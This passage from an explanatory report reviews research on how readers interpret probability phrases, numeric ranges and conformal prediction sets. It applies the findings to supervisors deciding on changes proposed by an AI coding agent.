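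Most of the new ranges' advantage over the American list came from two phrases at the ends of the scale. None of the British analysts' values for "remote chance" fell within the American range of 1–5%, and only 12% of their values for "almost certain" fell within 95–99%. When Ho and colleagues left these two phrases out, the American list matched 81% of judgments, slightly more than the 79% for the new ranges, according to the article's supplement. The American definitions in the middle of the scale were already close to what the analysts meant. Both averages assume that every judgment of "even chance" matched, and 27 analysts are too few to settle such a small difference.

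People don't seem to have ordinary phrases for very high or very low probabilities, so such phrases are hard to define by common usage. An author who needs to tell readers that something has a 99% chance has to give the number, because no familiar phrase will convey it reliably.

### Where the reader finds the numbers

Wintle and colleagues looked more closely at where to put the guidelines. They gave 924 members of the public, just over half of them from Australia, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. The sentences used the American list, in which "very unlikely" means 5–20%, "unlikely" 20–45%, "likely" 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95%. One group had no guidelines, a second could click a link to a table, a third could see the range by hovering over the phrase, and a fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence.

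| Format | Best estimates inside the range | Average overlap with the range |
|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 59% | 32% |
| Link to a table | 64% | 39% |
| Mouse-over note | 65% | 40% |
| Brackets in the sentence | 82% | 66% |

The link and the mouse-over note helped only a little, mainly because people often didn't use them. Only 47% of the people with the link opened the table, and they did so for an average of two of the eight sentences. About as many people reported using the mouse-over note, although the instructions had pointed it out. Among people who did use them, the overlap rose to 44% for the table and 49% for the note, well below the 66% for brackets. People who chose to look were probably more careful than average, whereas the brackets had worked on careful and careless readers alike.

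The success rates are much higher than in the climate studies. Without guidelines, 59% of the estimates were inside the American intelligence ranges, compared with 21% inside the IPCC's ranges in the 2012 study. The American ranges are no easier to hit by chance, since they average 20 points wide and the IPCC's about 22, but they are closer to where people naturally place the phrases. The Melbourne study therefore comes close to testing both repairs together, familiar definitions and numbers in the sentence, and its 82% success rate is the best result in this line of research. The comparison with the climate studies is loose, because the topic was different and the participants had already signed up to hear about a larger research project.

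The way the numbers are written may also matter. The IPCC studies used forms such as "greater than 90%", whereas the American list gives both ends of each range. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers' interpretations were pulled less toward 50% when the IPCC's ranges showed both ends, as in "66–100%", than when they showed one, as in "greater than 66%". Readers who see only one end may treat it as the estimate, or adjust too little from it. "Very likely (90–100%)" is therefore probably safer than "very likely (greater than 90%)", and it is no harder to write.

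Another experiment, published in 2021, tested whether readers need the words at all. It used NATO's list of probability phrases, in which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. About 1,200 people in Canada and the United States read an intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave either the phrase alone, the phrase with its range, or the range alone. Everyone had seen NATO's list beforehand, but half of the people who got the phrase alone had seen a version without the numbers. People who read the phrase with its range agreed with NATO's definitions much better than those who read only the phrase, but no better than those who read only the range.

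Readers who had only the phrase gave almost the same median estimates for "unlikely" and "likely", both at or close to 50%. About half of them had just seen the phrases defined in numbers, but this made no significant difference to their best estimates. About 11% of all the phrase-only readers gave 50% as their best estimate, lowest possible value and highest possible value, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. The researchers suspected that some people don't translate probability phrases into numbers. This tendency was unrelated to their skill with numbers.

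The wording of the forecast may have prompted some of the 50% answers. It stated how likely it was that "half of these civilians" would survive or die, so a reader unsure what number to give could have taken 50% from the word "half". People in the other groups read the same words but seldom answered 50%, presumably because they had a better number to use. The near-identical medians may therefore exaggerate how badly people read "likely" and "unlikely" in other sentences, but the finding that printing the range prevents the problem still holds.

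Authors often resist printing numbers because they fear that readers will mistake them for measurements. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial from 2004 to 2011 in which analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit wrote numbers beside their phrases, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first, particularly over percentages, but got used to the practice. The manager who ran the trial reported that it drew more attention to their judgments about probability. An AI system needs no such adjustment and could print a range every time, if its developers define one.

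The combined format can still mislead. In "likely (66–100%)", the range defines the word "likely", but a reader could think the authors estimated it for this particular finding. Budescu and colleagues would let authors print a narrower range, such as "likely (80–90%)", when the evidence supports it. This would give the reader more information, but the brackets would then sometimes hold a definition and sometimes an estimate, so authors would need to mark which one they mean.

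### Copying and comprehension

All these experiments score people by whether their answers match a guideline. When the sentence includes the guideline, a reader can match it by copying. Someone who sees "very likely (greater than 90%)" and sets the slider to 95% may have understood how strong the claim is, or may just have picked a number above 90%. The higher scores for the combined format could therefore reflect an easier test rather than better comprehension.

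There is some evidence that readers copy the ranges they are shown. In the Illinois experiment, readers gave narrower ranges when they saw narrower ranges. In the Melbourne study, copying raises the overlap score, which divides the part that two ranges share by the total span they cover. A reader who copies "5–20%" scores 100%, while one who understands the phrase well and answers 8–12% scores 4/15, or 27%. A later reanalysis used a measure that doesn't penalize narrower answers in this way and found higher agreement in every group, but the format made the same difference. The gain in best estimates, from 59% to 82%, doesn't depend on the overlap measure either, although readers could have copied there too by choosing any number inside the brackets.

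The Melbourne team also asked people afterwards what each phrase meant to them personally, without showing them a sentence or any guidelines. The people who had seen the numbers in brackets gave much the same answers as those who had seen no guidelines. They had used the numbers while they could see them, then gone back to their own meanings. An organization therefore cannot expect readers to keep applying the ranges after it stops printing them.

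When a supervisor is deciding about a single change, it may not matter whether they copied the number from the report. They need the intended probability when they decide, and copying 90% from the report gives them a better figure than guessing 67% from the phrase. Copying is a problem only if the supervisor can repeat the number but doesn't act on it.

Copying also can't explain all of the results. If everyone had copied, nearly all the estimates in the 2014 study would have been inside the ranges, but only 40% were. Some readers evidently saw the number and gave a different one. A person who discounts "greater than 90%" to 80% because the claim seems doubtful may have understood the sentence and disagreed with it. Participants were asked what the authors meant, so this counts as an error, but it is a different error from thinking that "very likely" means 80%. The experiments don't show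 which error a reader made, and a clearer format would help only readers who misunderstood the phrase.

Counting hits and misses also doesn't measure how large the errors are. Estimates of 89% and 20% for "very likely" both count as misses. When the sentence included numbers, the median estimate in the Illinois experiment was 90%, on the edge of the official range, so a slightly different boundary would have changed the score substantially. Budescu and colleagues' medians better show how a typical reader understood the phrases, and they can be compared with the thresholds from the login example.

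Suppose that supervisors read an agent's reports as the Illinois volunteers read the IPCC's sentences. The agent gives a change a 92% chance of being safe, and the supervisor has the road-gritter's threshold of 87.5%, so accepting the change is correct. If the agent reports that the change is "very likely" safe, the median supervisor reads this as 86% and orders a needless check. If the sentence also includes the numbers, the median supervisor reads it as 90%, four points higher, and correctly accepts the change.

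Suppose the agent instead describes the same change as "very unlikely" to fail. The supervisor should accept it if the chance of failure is below 12.5%. The median supervisor takes the phrase to mean a 33% chance without numbers and a 17% chance with them. Adding the numbers moves the estimate by 16 points, four times as far as in the previous example, but the supervisor orders a needless check with or without them.

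Reading the probability in a reassuring report as closer to 50% than intended leads at most to an unnecessary check, but misreading a warning this way can do more harm. If an agent reports that a change is "likely" to expose customers' passwords, a supervisor who takes that to mean 54%, the average reading in the 2012 study, will still stop the change, because 54% is far above any sensible threshold for doing so. But some responses, such as shutting down a service that thousands of people use, are disruptive enough to require a high probability. If a shutdown is worthwhile only above a 60% chance of a leak, a supervisor who reads "likely" as 54% will leave the service running when the agent meant 80%.

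These examples apply results about climate sentences to AI reports, but the experiments involved neither AI output nor decisions. An experiment testing whether the combined format improves oversight would have to give people AI reports with and without the numbers, and penalize both checking and missed errors.

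## Why does the same phrase lead readers to different beliefs and choices?

The US National Weather Service once told its forecasters to use "chance" in rain forecasts only for probabilities of 30%, 40% or 50%. When psychologists asked professional forecasters to interpret the word in medical sentences, they did not keep to that definition. On average, they read a "chance" that a soccer player's twisted ankle was sprained rather than broken as 39%, and a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot as 18%. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) concludes that "meanings cannot be legislated". Even one person gives the same word different probabilities in different sentences.

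### What the reader expects

When readers interpret a phrase, they seem to take into account that sprains are common and severe reactions to flu shots are rare. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox, 1986), the study of the forecasters, also gave students matched forecasts that differed only in how common the event was. For example, students took "probable" snow in the North Carolina mountains to mean a higher probability in December than in October. Their answers looked like an average of the phrase's usual meaning and the event's base rate. The base rate had a large effect on how they read words for middling and high probabilities, such as "possible" and "usually", but much less effect on words for low ones, such as "rarely".

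Suppose an agent warns that each of two changes is "likely" to lock customers out, and means 80% both times. The supervisor takes "likely" on its own to mean 70%. Before the warnings, the supervisor would have put the risk at about 50% for the first change, which rewrites the password check, and 2% for the second, which corrects a spelling mistake on the login page. If the supervisor averages each of these expectations with the 70%, the resulting estimates are 60% and 36%. The supervisor discounts the second warning far more, although it is the more surprising one.

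A reader who doesn't know what number the sender had in mind can reasonably use the base rate to guess that it was lower for a rare event. But the sender has presumably allowed for the base rate already, so a reader who averages it in counts it twice.

Context can still affect how readers interpret a probability when it is given as a number. Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%* (1999), told people that a traveler had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. Some people believed the trip was to Calcutta and others believed it was to Honolulu. The Calcutta group tended to describe infection as more likely, for example as "somewhat unlikely" rather than "quite unlikely", and later remembered the number as higher.

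### How bad the event would be

Severity is harder to study, because serious events are usually also rare. *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), by Weber and Hilton, tried to separate severity from rarity. People read that a doctor had used a phrase such as "slight chance" about warts, a stomach ulcer or skin cancer, and estimated the probability the doctor had in mind. At first the estimates were lower for the more serious conditions, which the researchers attributed to lower base rates. The researchers then told people that all the conditions were equally common. According to Patt and Schrag, estimates then rose with severity, but fell for life-threatening conditions.

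Other findings leave the direction of the effect unclear. Patt and Schrag's own students took the same phrase to mean a lower probability for a hurricane than for snow flurries. Wallsten and Budescu cite a study in which cancer patients read probability phrases much the same way whether the side effect of a blood transfusion was illness or death.

Readers may disagree partly because they guess at the sender's motives. Patt and Schrag suggested that a reader who expects exaggeration will lower their estimate of how likely a serious event is, and a reader who expects tact should raise it. Dhami and Mandel's *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (2022) describes an experiment in which people had to tell a friend that the friend's stocks had a 50% chance of losing value. Those who wanted to spare the friend's feelings were more likely to call this "a small probability", while those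 who only wanted to inform were more likely to call it "evenly probable". When an agent reports "a slight chance that this change exposes customers' passwords", one supervisor may think the agent flags every remote danger, and another may think it is softening bad news.

### What the event is

Readers can also disagree about what counts as the predicted event. Wallsten and Budescu call an event precise if every outcome clearly either counts as an example of it or doesn't. A noon temperature above 75°F is precise, whereas a warm noon is vague. They argue that a vague event can't have a precise probability, so it makes little sense to forecast "a 70% chance that the temperature at noon will be warm". Replacing "very likely safe" with "92% safe" would not help two supervisors who disagree about what counts as safe.

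A probability phrase can change the event that readers picture. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues showed people a graph of projected sea-level rise and asked them to complete a sentence with an amount. When the sentence called the rise "unlikely", 61% chose an amount outside the range the climate models projected. When it said there was "a small possibility", 23% did. In a second experiment, where the graph showed how many models supported each amount, the figures were 60% and 11%. People who understood the graph chose amounts outside the range as often as those who didn't.

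When asked for a number, these readers put "unlikely" at around 20%, but they used the word for outcomes that no model had produced. If an agent reports that "a large rise in failed logins is unlikely", a supervisor may picture a far larger rise than the agent meant and so dismiss the warning.

### Negative words

In the Illinois experiment on IPCC sentences, readers had particular trouble with "very unlikely". Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *Never Say "Not"*, reanalyzed the data to compare the phrase with "very likely". Readers with no guide to the phrases put "very likely" at 81% on average. Treating "very unlikely" as its mirror image would have given 19%, but the average was 35%. Even when the sentence included the official range, the averages were 83% and 30%. Readers also agreed less about what "very unlikely" meant. In three of the four groups, about a quarter of readers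 thought it could mean a probability above 80%.

Some of these people may have lost track of which way the scale ran. A researcher in another study overheard a participant in a London park planning to give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded positive. The double negatives in some of the climate sentences may also have contributed to the difference, and Smithson and colleagues could not separate the two causes. But Dhami and Mandel note that readers also disagreed more about negative phrases in the Melbourne study of intelligence reports, so double negatives are probably not the whole explanation.

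Negative phrases can also change what readers do with a probability they have understood. A positive phrase such as "a small possibility" draws attention to the event happening, and a negative one such as "unlikely" draws attention to it not happening. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun called this property directionality and tested it by asking people to finish a sentence. In a version of this test, Juanchich and colleagues asked people to choose how to complete a flood forecast, with either a reason for the flood ("It is close to the river") or a reason against it ("It is far from the river"). In a separate task, people judged whether a climate scientist who used the phrase agreed with other scientists.

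| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against the flood | Thought the scientist disagreed with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 19% | 91% | 53% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 35% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% | 26% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% | 22% |

People gave "unlikely" a slightly higher probability than "a small possibility", but they were over four times as likely to explain why the event would not happen when they read "unlikely". "The likelihood is low" had nearly the same effect, though it contains no negation. Readers treat numbers like positive phrases such as "a small possibility". In a later experiment, 79% of readers thought that "a 10–33% probability" of 3°C of warming pointed to the warming happening, compared with 34% for "unlikely".

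Directionality appears to affect choices too, although less consistently than it affects attention. In a computer game, people who read that a landslide was "unlikely" were less willing to evacuate than people who read that it had "a small probability". Positive wording also produces more false alarms, so it does not always lead to better choices. In the experiment on 3°C of warming, however, readers were about equally concerned whichever phrase they saw.

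In the login example, an agent could report that the change is "unlikely to lock customers out" or that there is "a small chance" that it will. Suppose two supervisors each receive one of these sentences and both take it to mean 20%. At the road-gritter's threshold, both should check, but the supervisor who read "unlikely" may still be more inclined to let the change through.

### Other languages

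The IPCC publishes its reports in six languages, so readers' interpretations also depend on how its phrases are translated. Researchers asked 110 British and 84 Chinese psychology students what probability each phrase meant. The Chinese edition of the 2007 report had translated "unlikely" with a word that literally means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students said it meant a probability of zero. The researchers replaced it with a better translation, but the two groups still differed. The Chinese students' median was 70% for "very likely" and 50% for both "likely" and "about as likely as not". Only 6% of them put the phrases in the order the IPCC intended, compared with 37% of the British students.

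The researchers then repeated the test with visitors to parks in London and Jinan. The Chinese medians for "likely" and "very likely" were the same as before, but this time the Chinese readers did better than the British with "very unlikely". Both tests presented the phrases outside sentences and without a translation table. The results can't show whether the Chinese terms were poor translations or whether Chinese has no close equivalents.

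Organizations that share a language also disagree. The National Weather Service's rule for rain allowed "likely" only for a 60% or 70% chance. But according to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, the service treated "likely" as 80–100% in a report on a 1997 survey in Juneau, Alaska. Juneau residents put it at 62.5% on average.

### Why nobody asks

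People could clear up many of these misunderstandings by asking what number the sender meant, but they seldom see a reason to. "Likely" is such an ordinary word that each side assumes the other uses it the same way, which Wallsten and Budescu call the "illusion of communication". Sherman Kent's colleagues had all agreed to the phrase "serious possibility" before they discovered how widely their odds differed.

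People usually don't understand a probability phrase in the same way. In one experiment, 20 people used 111 different phrases to describe 11 probabilities. Receivers also generally take a phrase to mean something closer to 50% than the sender intended. Dhami and Mandel cite research in which people's sense of whether they had communicated successfully was unrelated to whether they had.

Supervisors learn only slowly from experience that they have misread a phrase. If an agent uses "very likely" to mean a 92% chance that a change will work and the supervisor takes it to mean 75%, the agent's figure implies about one failure in ten such changes and the supervisor's implies two or three. The supervisor would need to keep records for some time to notice the difference.

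### Correct translation may not be enough

Most proposals for better reporting assume that a reader who gets the right number from a phrase will act as if they had seen the number. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, tested this on 200 people in Britain, who each drew one lottery ticket per round for five rounds. A winning ticket was worth 200 pence and a losing one nothing. Of the 200, 149 saw the chance of winning as an IPCC phrase and 51 saw it as a number.

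After drawing each ticket, people named the lowest price at which they would sell it. The computer then made a random offer between 0 and 200 pence. If the offer was above their price, they sold the ticket for the amount offered, and otherwise they kept it. People did best by naming what the ticket was worth to them, because a higher price could make them miss a good offer and a lower one could make them sell for too little. One of the five rounds, chosen at random, counted for real money.

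| Phrase | Number | Average winnings from the ticket | Average price, phrase group | Average price, number group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 1% | 2p | 76p | 75p |
| Unlikely | 25% | 50p | 89p | 98p |
| About as likely as not | 50% | 100p | 109p | 120p |
| Likely | 75% | 150p | 140p | 154p |
| Virtually certain | 99% | 198p | 163p | 173p |

The phrase group set lower prices than the number group for the three tickets with the best chances. They may simply have read the phrases as lower probabilities, so the researchers asked them afterwards what number each phrase meant. Answers for "likely" ran from 25% to 100%, with a median of 70%. Bodenberger and Thommes then compared the 61 people who had translated "likely" as 75–80% with people of similar age and the same gender in the number group. These 61 had understood the phrase as intended but still priced the ticket about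 23 pence lower. For "about as likely as not", the corresponding gap was 14 pence.

On a 200-pence prize, a gap of 23 pence equals about 12 percentage points. Suppose a supervisor should accept any change with at least a 70% chance of being safe. If the same gap applied to their decisions, they could correctly take "likely safe" to mean 75% but act as though it meant 63%, and order an unnecessary check.

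Bodenberger and Thommes attribute the gap to ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Daniel Ellsberg demonstrated it in 1961 with two urns of 100 balls, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with an unknown mixture of the two colors. People preferred to bet on the first urn, although they had no reason to think either color was more likely in the second. Similarly, a reader who translates "likely" as 75% can't be sure that the sender meant 75%. This doubt alone shouldn't lower the price. If 65%, 75% and 85% seem equally plausible, the overall chance of winning is still 75% and the ticket is worth 150 pence on average.

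But a lower price could also be reasonable. Someone whose best guess is 75% may think the true figure could be much lower but not much higher. If 50%, 75% and 85% seem equally plausible, the average is 70% and the ticket is worth 140 pence. This could explain some of the gap for "likely", but it is less convincing for "about as likely as not", where readers have no obvious reason to expect larger errors below their best guess than above it.

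The evidence for the gap is also weak. With only 51 people in the number group, the 23-pence estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 44 pence. Before matching, comparisons of the prices for the three best tickets gave p-values between 0.075 and 0.092, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The matched results for "likely" and "about as likely as not" do meet that threshold, but neither would after correcting for testing five probabilities. Matching also loses some of the benefit of random assignment, since people who translate "likely" as 75% may differ from others in how they price tickets. Oddly, the gap for "likely" grew from 13 to 23 pence when the analysis left out people who had misread the phrase, although it should have shrunk if misreading had contributed to it.

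The prices raise another doubt because many people may not have understood the pricing procedure. Everyone had passed comprehension checks, yet both groups wanted about 75 pence for a ticket that would win 2 pence on average. Phrases also moved the average price further from the ticket's true value at 75% but closer to it at 50%.

Earlier experiments mostly found that words and numbers led to equally good decisions. In one that Wallsten and Budescu review, people won 1.2% more and lost 4.7% less with numbers, but their bids were almost identical. The bidders had supplied the phrases themselves, which should have reduced the ambiguity. But in a follow-up, one person chose the phrases and another placed the bids, and the average bids were again the same.

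People can decide in different ways even when the averages are equal. In another experiment, people's rankings of gambles followed the size of the prizes when the probabilities were given in words, but followed the probabilities when these were given in numbers. People seem to give less weight to whatever they know less precisely. A supervisor who knows the cost of a failure to the dollar, but is told only that it is "unlikely", may therefore give too much weight to the cost.

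### Why senders prefer words

People keep using probability phrases despite these problems. Wallsten and Budescu describe a survey of 442 students in which 65% preferred to express uncertainty in words, but 70% preferred to receive it in numbers. About a third held both preferences, and almost nobody preferred to express it in numbers and receive it in words. Those who favored words found them easier, more natural and more personal, while those who favored numbers wanted precision.

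The senders' preference for words is not universal. In *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* (2020), Juanchich and Sirota question how general it is. According to Dhami and Mandel, people tend to use words when they are unsure because they lack knowledge, and numbers when the outcome itself varies.

Numbers help most when a reader has to combine several reports. People who receive two numerical forecasts tend to average them, but people who receive two verbal forecasts tend to count each one as further evidence and end up with a more extreme estimate than either forecast gave. If two agents each report a 60% chance of a fault, a supervisor would stay at about 60%, but two reports of "likely" might lead the same supervisor to think a fault is very likely. Agreement can justify a higher estimate if the agents have different evidence, but not if both have looked at the same test results.

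Senders can also use words to protect their reputations. If an improbable event happens, a forecaster who called it "doubtful" loses more credibility than one who said there was "a small chance", because the second phrase points towards the event. A forecaster who wrote "20%" also loses less credibility than one who wrote "unlikely". A sender who wants to look right can therefore choose a phrase that points towards the outcome they expect people to remember. This is harder to do with numbers, and anyone can check a forecaster's past numbers against what happened. Dhami and Mandel count that as an advantage because the feedback helps forecasters improve, but a sender who expects blame for a bad record has a reason to keep using words such as "likely".

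## How do people read ranges and sets of possible answers?

A sender who uses numbers instead of words often has a range to report rather than a single figure. The coding agent from the login example might report that its change will take the service offline for 20 to 60 minutes, that the change has an 88–95% chance of being safe, or that the fault behind some failed logins is in either the password check or the database. All three reports include several possibilities, but the reports mean different things.

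"20 to 60 minutes" is a range for a quantity, the length of the outage, so the supervisor can check afterwards whether the range contained the true value. If the agent calls its ranges 95% ranges, about 95 in 100 of them should contain the true value. The supervisor can't tell from the end points whether 40 minutes is more likely than 58. If the agent gives no percentage, the supervisor also can't tell how often outages will fall outside the range.

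"88–95%" is a range for a probability. The change will either be safe or not, so no outcome can fall inside or outside this range. Its width shows how rough the agent's estimate is. As with the lottery tickets, that roughness makes no difference to someone who must decide at once and cares only about average cost. The roughness matters when the range includes the supervisor's threshold and there is time to learn more. At the road-gritter's threshold of 87.5%, the supervisor can accept the change on a report of 88–95%, but a report of 80–95% might justify more tests first.

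"The password check or the database" is a prediction set, a list of candidate answers that should contain the right one a stated share of the time. The supervisor can't tell from the list which answer is more likely.

### How readers fill in a range

Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, ran three studies of how likely people think the different values in a range are. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, participants chose whether all values were equally likely, central values were more likely, or extreme values were more likely. Without other clues, they split fairly evenly between the first two answers, and a small percentage chose the third. The pattern was similar for ranges of quantities and ranges of probabilities. More people thought central values were more likely when they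 also saw a best estimate or a bell curve.

Treating every value in a range as equally likely can change a decision. Suppose the agent's 95% range for the outage is 20 to 60 minutes, and the supervisor has a 50-minute maintenance window. If the possible lengths follow a bell curve around 40 minutes, the chance of overrunning is about 16%. A supervisor who spreads the 95% evenly over the range will put it at about 26%. If the supervisor postpones any change with more than a 20% chance of overrunning, they will delay this one needlessly.

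Wide ranges seem to encourage the flat reading, in which every value in the range is equally likely. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave 194 students the average yearly rainfall of fictitious towns, with a range that would contain the total in 60%, 75%, 90% or 95% of years. All the ranges fitted the same bell curve. The students then estimated the chance that next year's rainfall would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. A flat shape fitted the answers best for 94 students when they saw the 95% range, but for only 32 when they saw the 60% range. The correct chance of being within 6 inches was 68%, and those 94 students underestimated it by 20 points on average. The researchers inferred each shape from just three quick guesses, so the counts are rough. But the 95% range, the conventional choice in science, gave readers a worse idea of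 how likely values near the middle were than the 60% or 75% range did.

Readers can also favour one end of a range. Van der Bles and colleagues describe an early experiment in which people read that a chemical in drinking water most likely had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing cancer, but that the chance could be anywhere from zero to 10 in 1,000,000. About half thought the highest figure was correct.

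People's existing beliefs partly determine which end of a range they favor. In *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) found that people's motivations and worldviews affected which values in a range they thought likely, even after the researchers accounted for numeracy and reasoning ability. A supervisor who wants to release a change may therefore read "80–95%" as nearly 95%, while a colleague who distrusts the agent may read it as little more than 80%. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear, and in one case a graph eliminated it.

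### Why a wider range sounds less certain

A wider range is more likely to contain the truth, but it also suggests the forecaster knows less. In *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues tested which idea people find more natural. In five experiments, 923 students and online workers in Britain, Norway and the United States compared forecasts from two teams of climate scientists. One team might predict warming of 1.1°C to 6.4°C and the other 2.2°C to 5.4°C.

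Some participants had to say which forecast "conveys more certainty", and most chose the narrow one. This is reasonable, since a narrow forecast is more informative. Others had to say which forecast was more likely or more certain to be correct. The only right answer is the wide one, because it contains every value in the narrow one, but only about 40% chose it, and a quarter chose the narrow one. In a sixth experiment, the researchers explained both ways of thinking to 105 students in Oslo, who still found it slightly more intuitive that wide ranges mean uncertainty.

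An agent that widens its estimate from 30–50 minutes to 20–60 minutes to be right more often may seem less reliable. Another agent that always gives narrow ranges will look better until someone compares its estimates with what happened.

Stating the percentage helps. Løhre and colleagues cite a later study in which most people judged a wide range with a 90% probability more certain than a narrow one with a 50% probability. They also suggest giving two ranges, although this makes the message more complex. The agent could report a 50% range of 33 to 47 minutes and a 95% range of 20 to 60 minutes. Giving both should also discourage the flat reading, because the supervisor can see that half the probability lies in about a third of the wider range.

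A forecaster who gives only one end of a range can mislead. Teigen (2022) points out in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* that "more than 100 people" suggests a crowd and "less than 200" suggests a shortfall, though both could describe the same event. Similarly, an agent may make an outage sound shorter by reporting "less than 60 minutes" than by reporting "more than 20 minutes".

### Whether ranges cost trust

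Experts often leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested whether this fear is justified. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Some readers also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

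| What readers saw | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number (1–7) | Trust in the report's writers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the figure seem more uncertain but had no significant effect on trust, while the verbal statement reduced trust in the number by one point. Across the four online experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for verbal statements, and barely affected trust in the source. The researchers then tested ranges in an article about unemployment on the BBC News website and surveyed 1,531 of its readers. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as those who saw only "3.9%".

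The comparison between ranges and words is not quite fair. Readers of the range could see that the error was at most about 5%, whereas readers of "somewhat higher or lower" could imagine a much larger one. People should trust a number less if it seems less exact, so the lower trust in the worded version may have been sensible. This is still a good reason to print the range.

More worryingly, halving or doubling the width of the range in the second experiment did not significantly change how uncertain readers found the figure. They apparently noticed that there was a range but paid little attention to its width. Width mattered a great deal in Løhre and colleagues' experiments, but those participants had to compare two ranges side by side. A supervisor usually gets one range at a time, so an agent should probably include a comparison, such as the usual width for similar tasks.

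Admitting uncertainty can increase trust. In an experiment on 1,174 American adults, some read only the most likely rise in sea level, while others also saw best or worst cases (Stanford News, 2019). According to Springer Nature Communities' *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, some uncertainty could make the scientists more credible, but the effect had limits.

### Weather forecasts and decisions

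Whether the extra numbers improve decisions matters more to an overseer than trust does. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested this in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, using a task much like the parking-lot example. Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided whether to salt the roads on each of 120 simulated nights. Salting cost money, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a much larger penalty. Some participants saw only a predicted low temperature. Others also saw how uncertain that prediction was, a recommendation on whether to salt, or both.

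*Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, a dissertation by Grounds from the same group, reports that people made better decisions when they had the probabilities. In a later experiment, LeClerc and Joslyn gave 354 students advice from a decision aid and varied how often it gave false alarms. Warnings worked best when they included a probability, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

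One helpful kind of forecast gave the chance of the event that mattered, such as a 30% chance of a temperature below freezing, so people didn't have to work it out from a range of temperatures. In the outage example, the agent could report "a 16% chance of running past the 50-minute window", and it would no longer matter whether the supervisor imagines a flat distribution or a bell curve. But the agent would have to know the length of the window. The participants also knew their costs exactly and made the same decision many times, which supervisors of AI systems seldom do.

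### How to build a prediction set

A classifier is a model that chooses from a fixed list of labels and gives each one a probability. Those probabilities are often poorly calibrated. Conformal prediction uses them to build sets of labels that contain the right one at a rate the developer chooses. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the common "split" version, in which the developer sets aside some cases with known answers that the model was not trained on.

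Suppose a model sorts login faults into four possible causes. The developer wants sets of causes that include the true one 80% of the time, and has nine past faults to calibrate them with. The developer first scores each past fault as 1 minus the probability the model gave to its true cause. A higher score means a worse prediction. The nine scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.90.

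Next, the developer adds one to the number of past faults, multiplies the result by the target rate, and rounds up if necessary. Here, (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest score, 0.75. For a new fault, the set contains every cause with a score of 0.75 or less, which means every cause the model gives a probability of at least 25%.

| Cause | Probability for fault A | Probability for fault B |
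|---|---|---|
| Password check | 88% | 40% |
| Database | 7% | 30% |
| Network | 3% | 26% |
| Browser | 2% | 4% |
| **Prediction set** | Password check | Password check, database, network |

The method works because a new fault is the same kind of fault as the nine old ones. If the ten faults come in random order, the new one's score is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. In eight of the ten ranks, its score is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the true cause. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a bad model produces larger sets.

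### Why the guarantee does not cover the case in hand

The 80% is an average over cases. Suppose 80 of the next 100 faults are routine and 20 are unusual. The sets could contain the true cause for 70 of the routine faults (88%) and 10 of the unusual ones (50%). The average is 80%, but a supervisor who knows a fault is unusual should give its set only a 50% chance of containing the true cause.

Even specialists describe prediction sets loosely. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes a 95% set containing diseases B and D as meaning that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". A doctor could easily take this as the probability for the patient in the room, which the method doesn't guarantee.

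The guarantee is also an average across all the samples of past cases the developer might have collected. With a sample of only nine cases, there is about a one-in-five chance that the resulting threshold will include the correct answer less than 70% of the time in the long run. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians may rely on too few cases because the usual guarantee holds for any number. The guarantee no longer holds if new cases differ from the old ones, as they would if an agent moved to an unfamiliar codebase.

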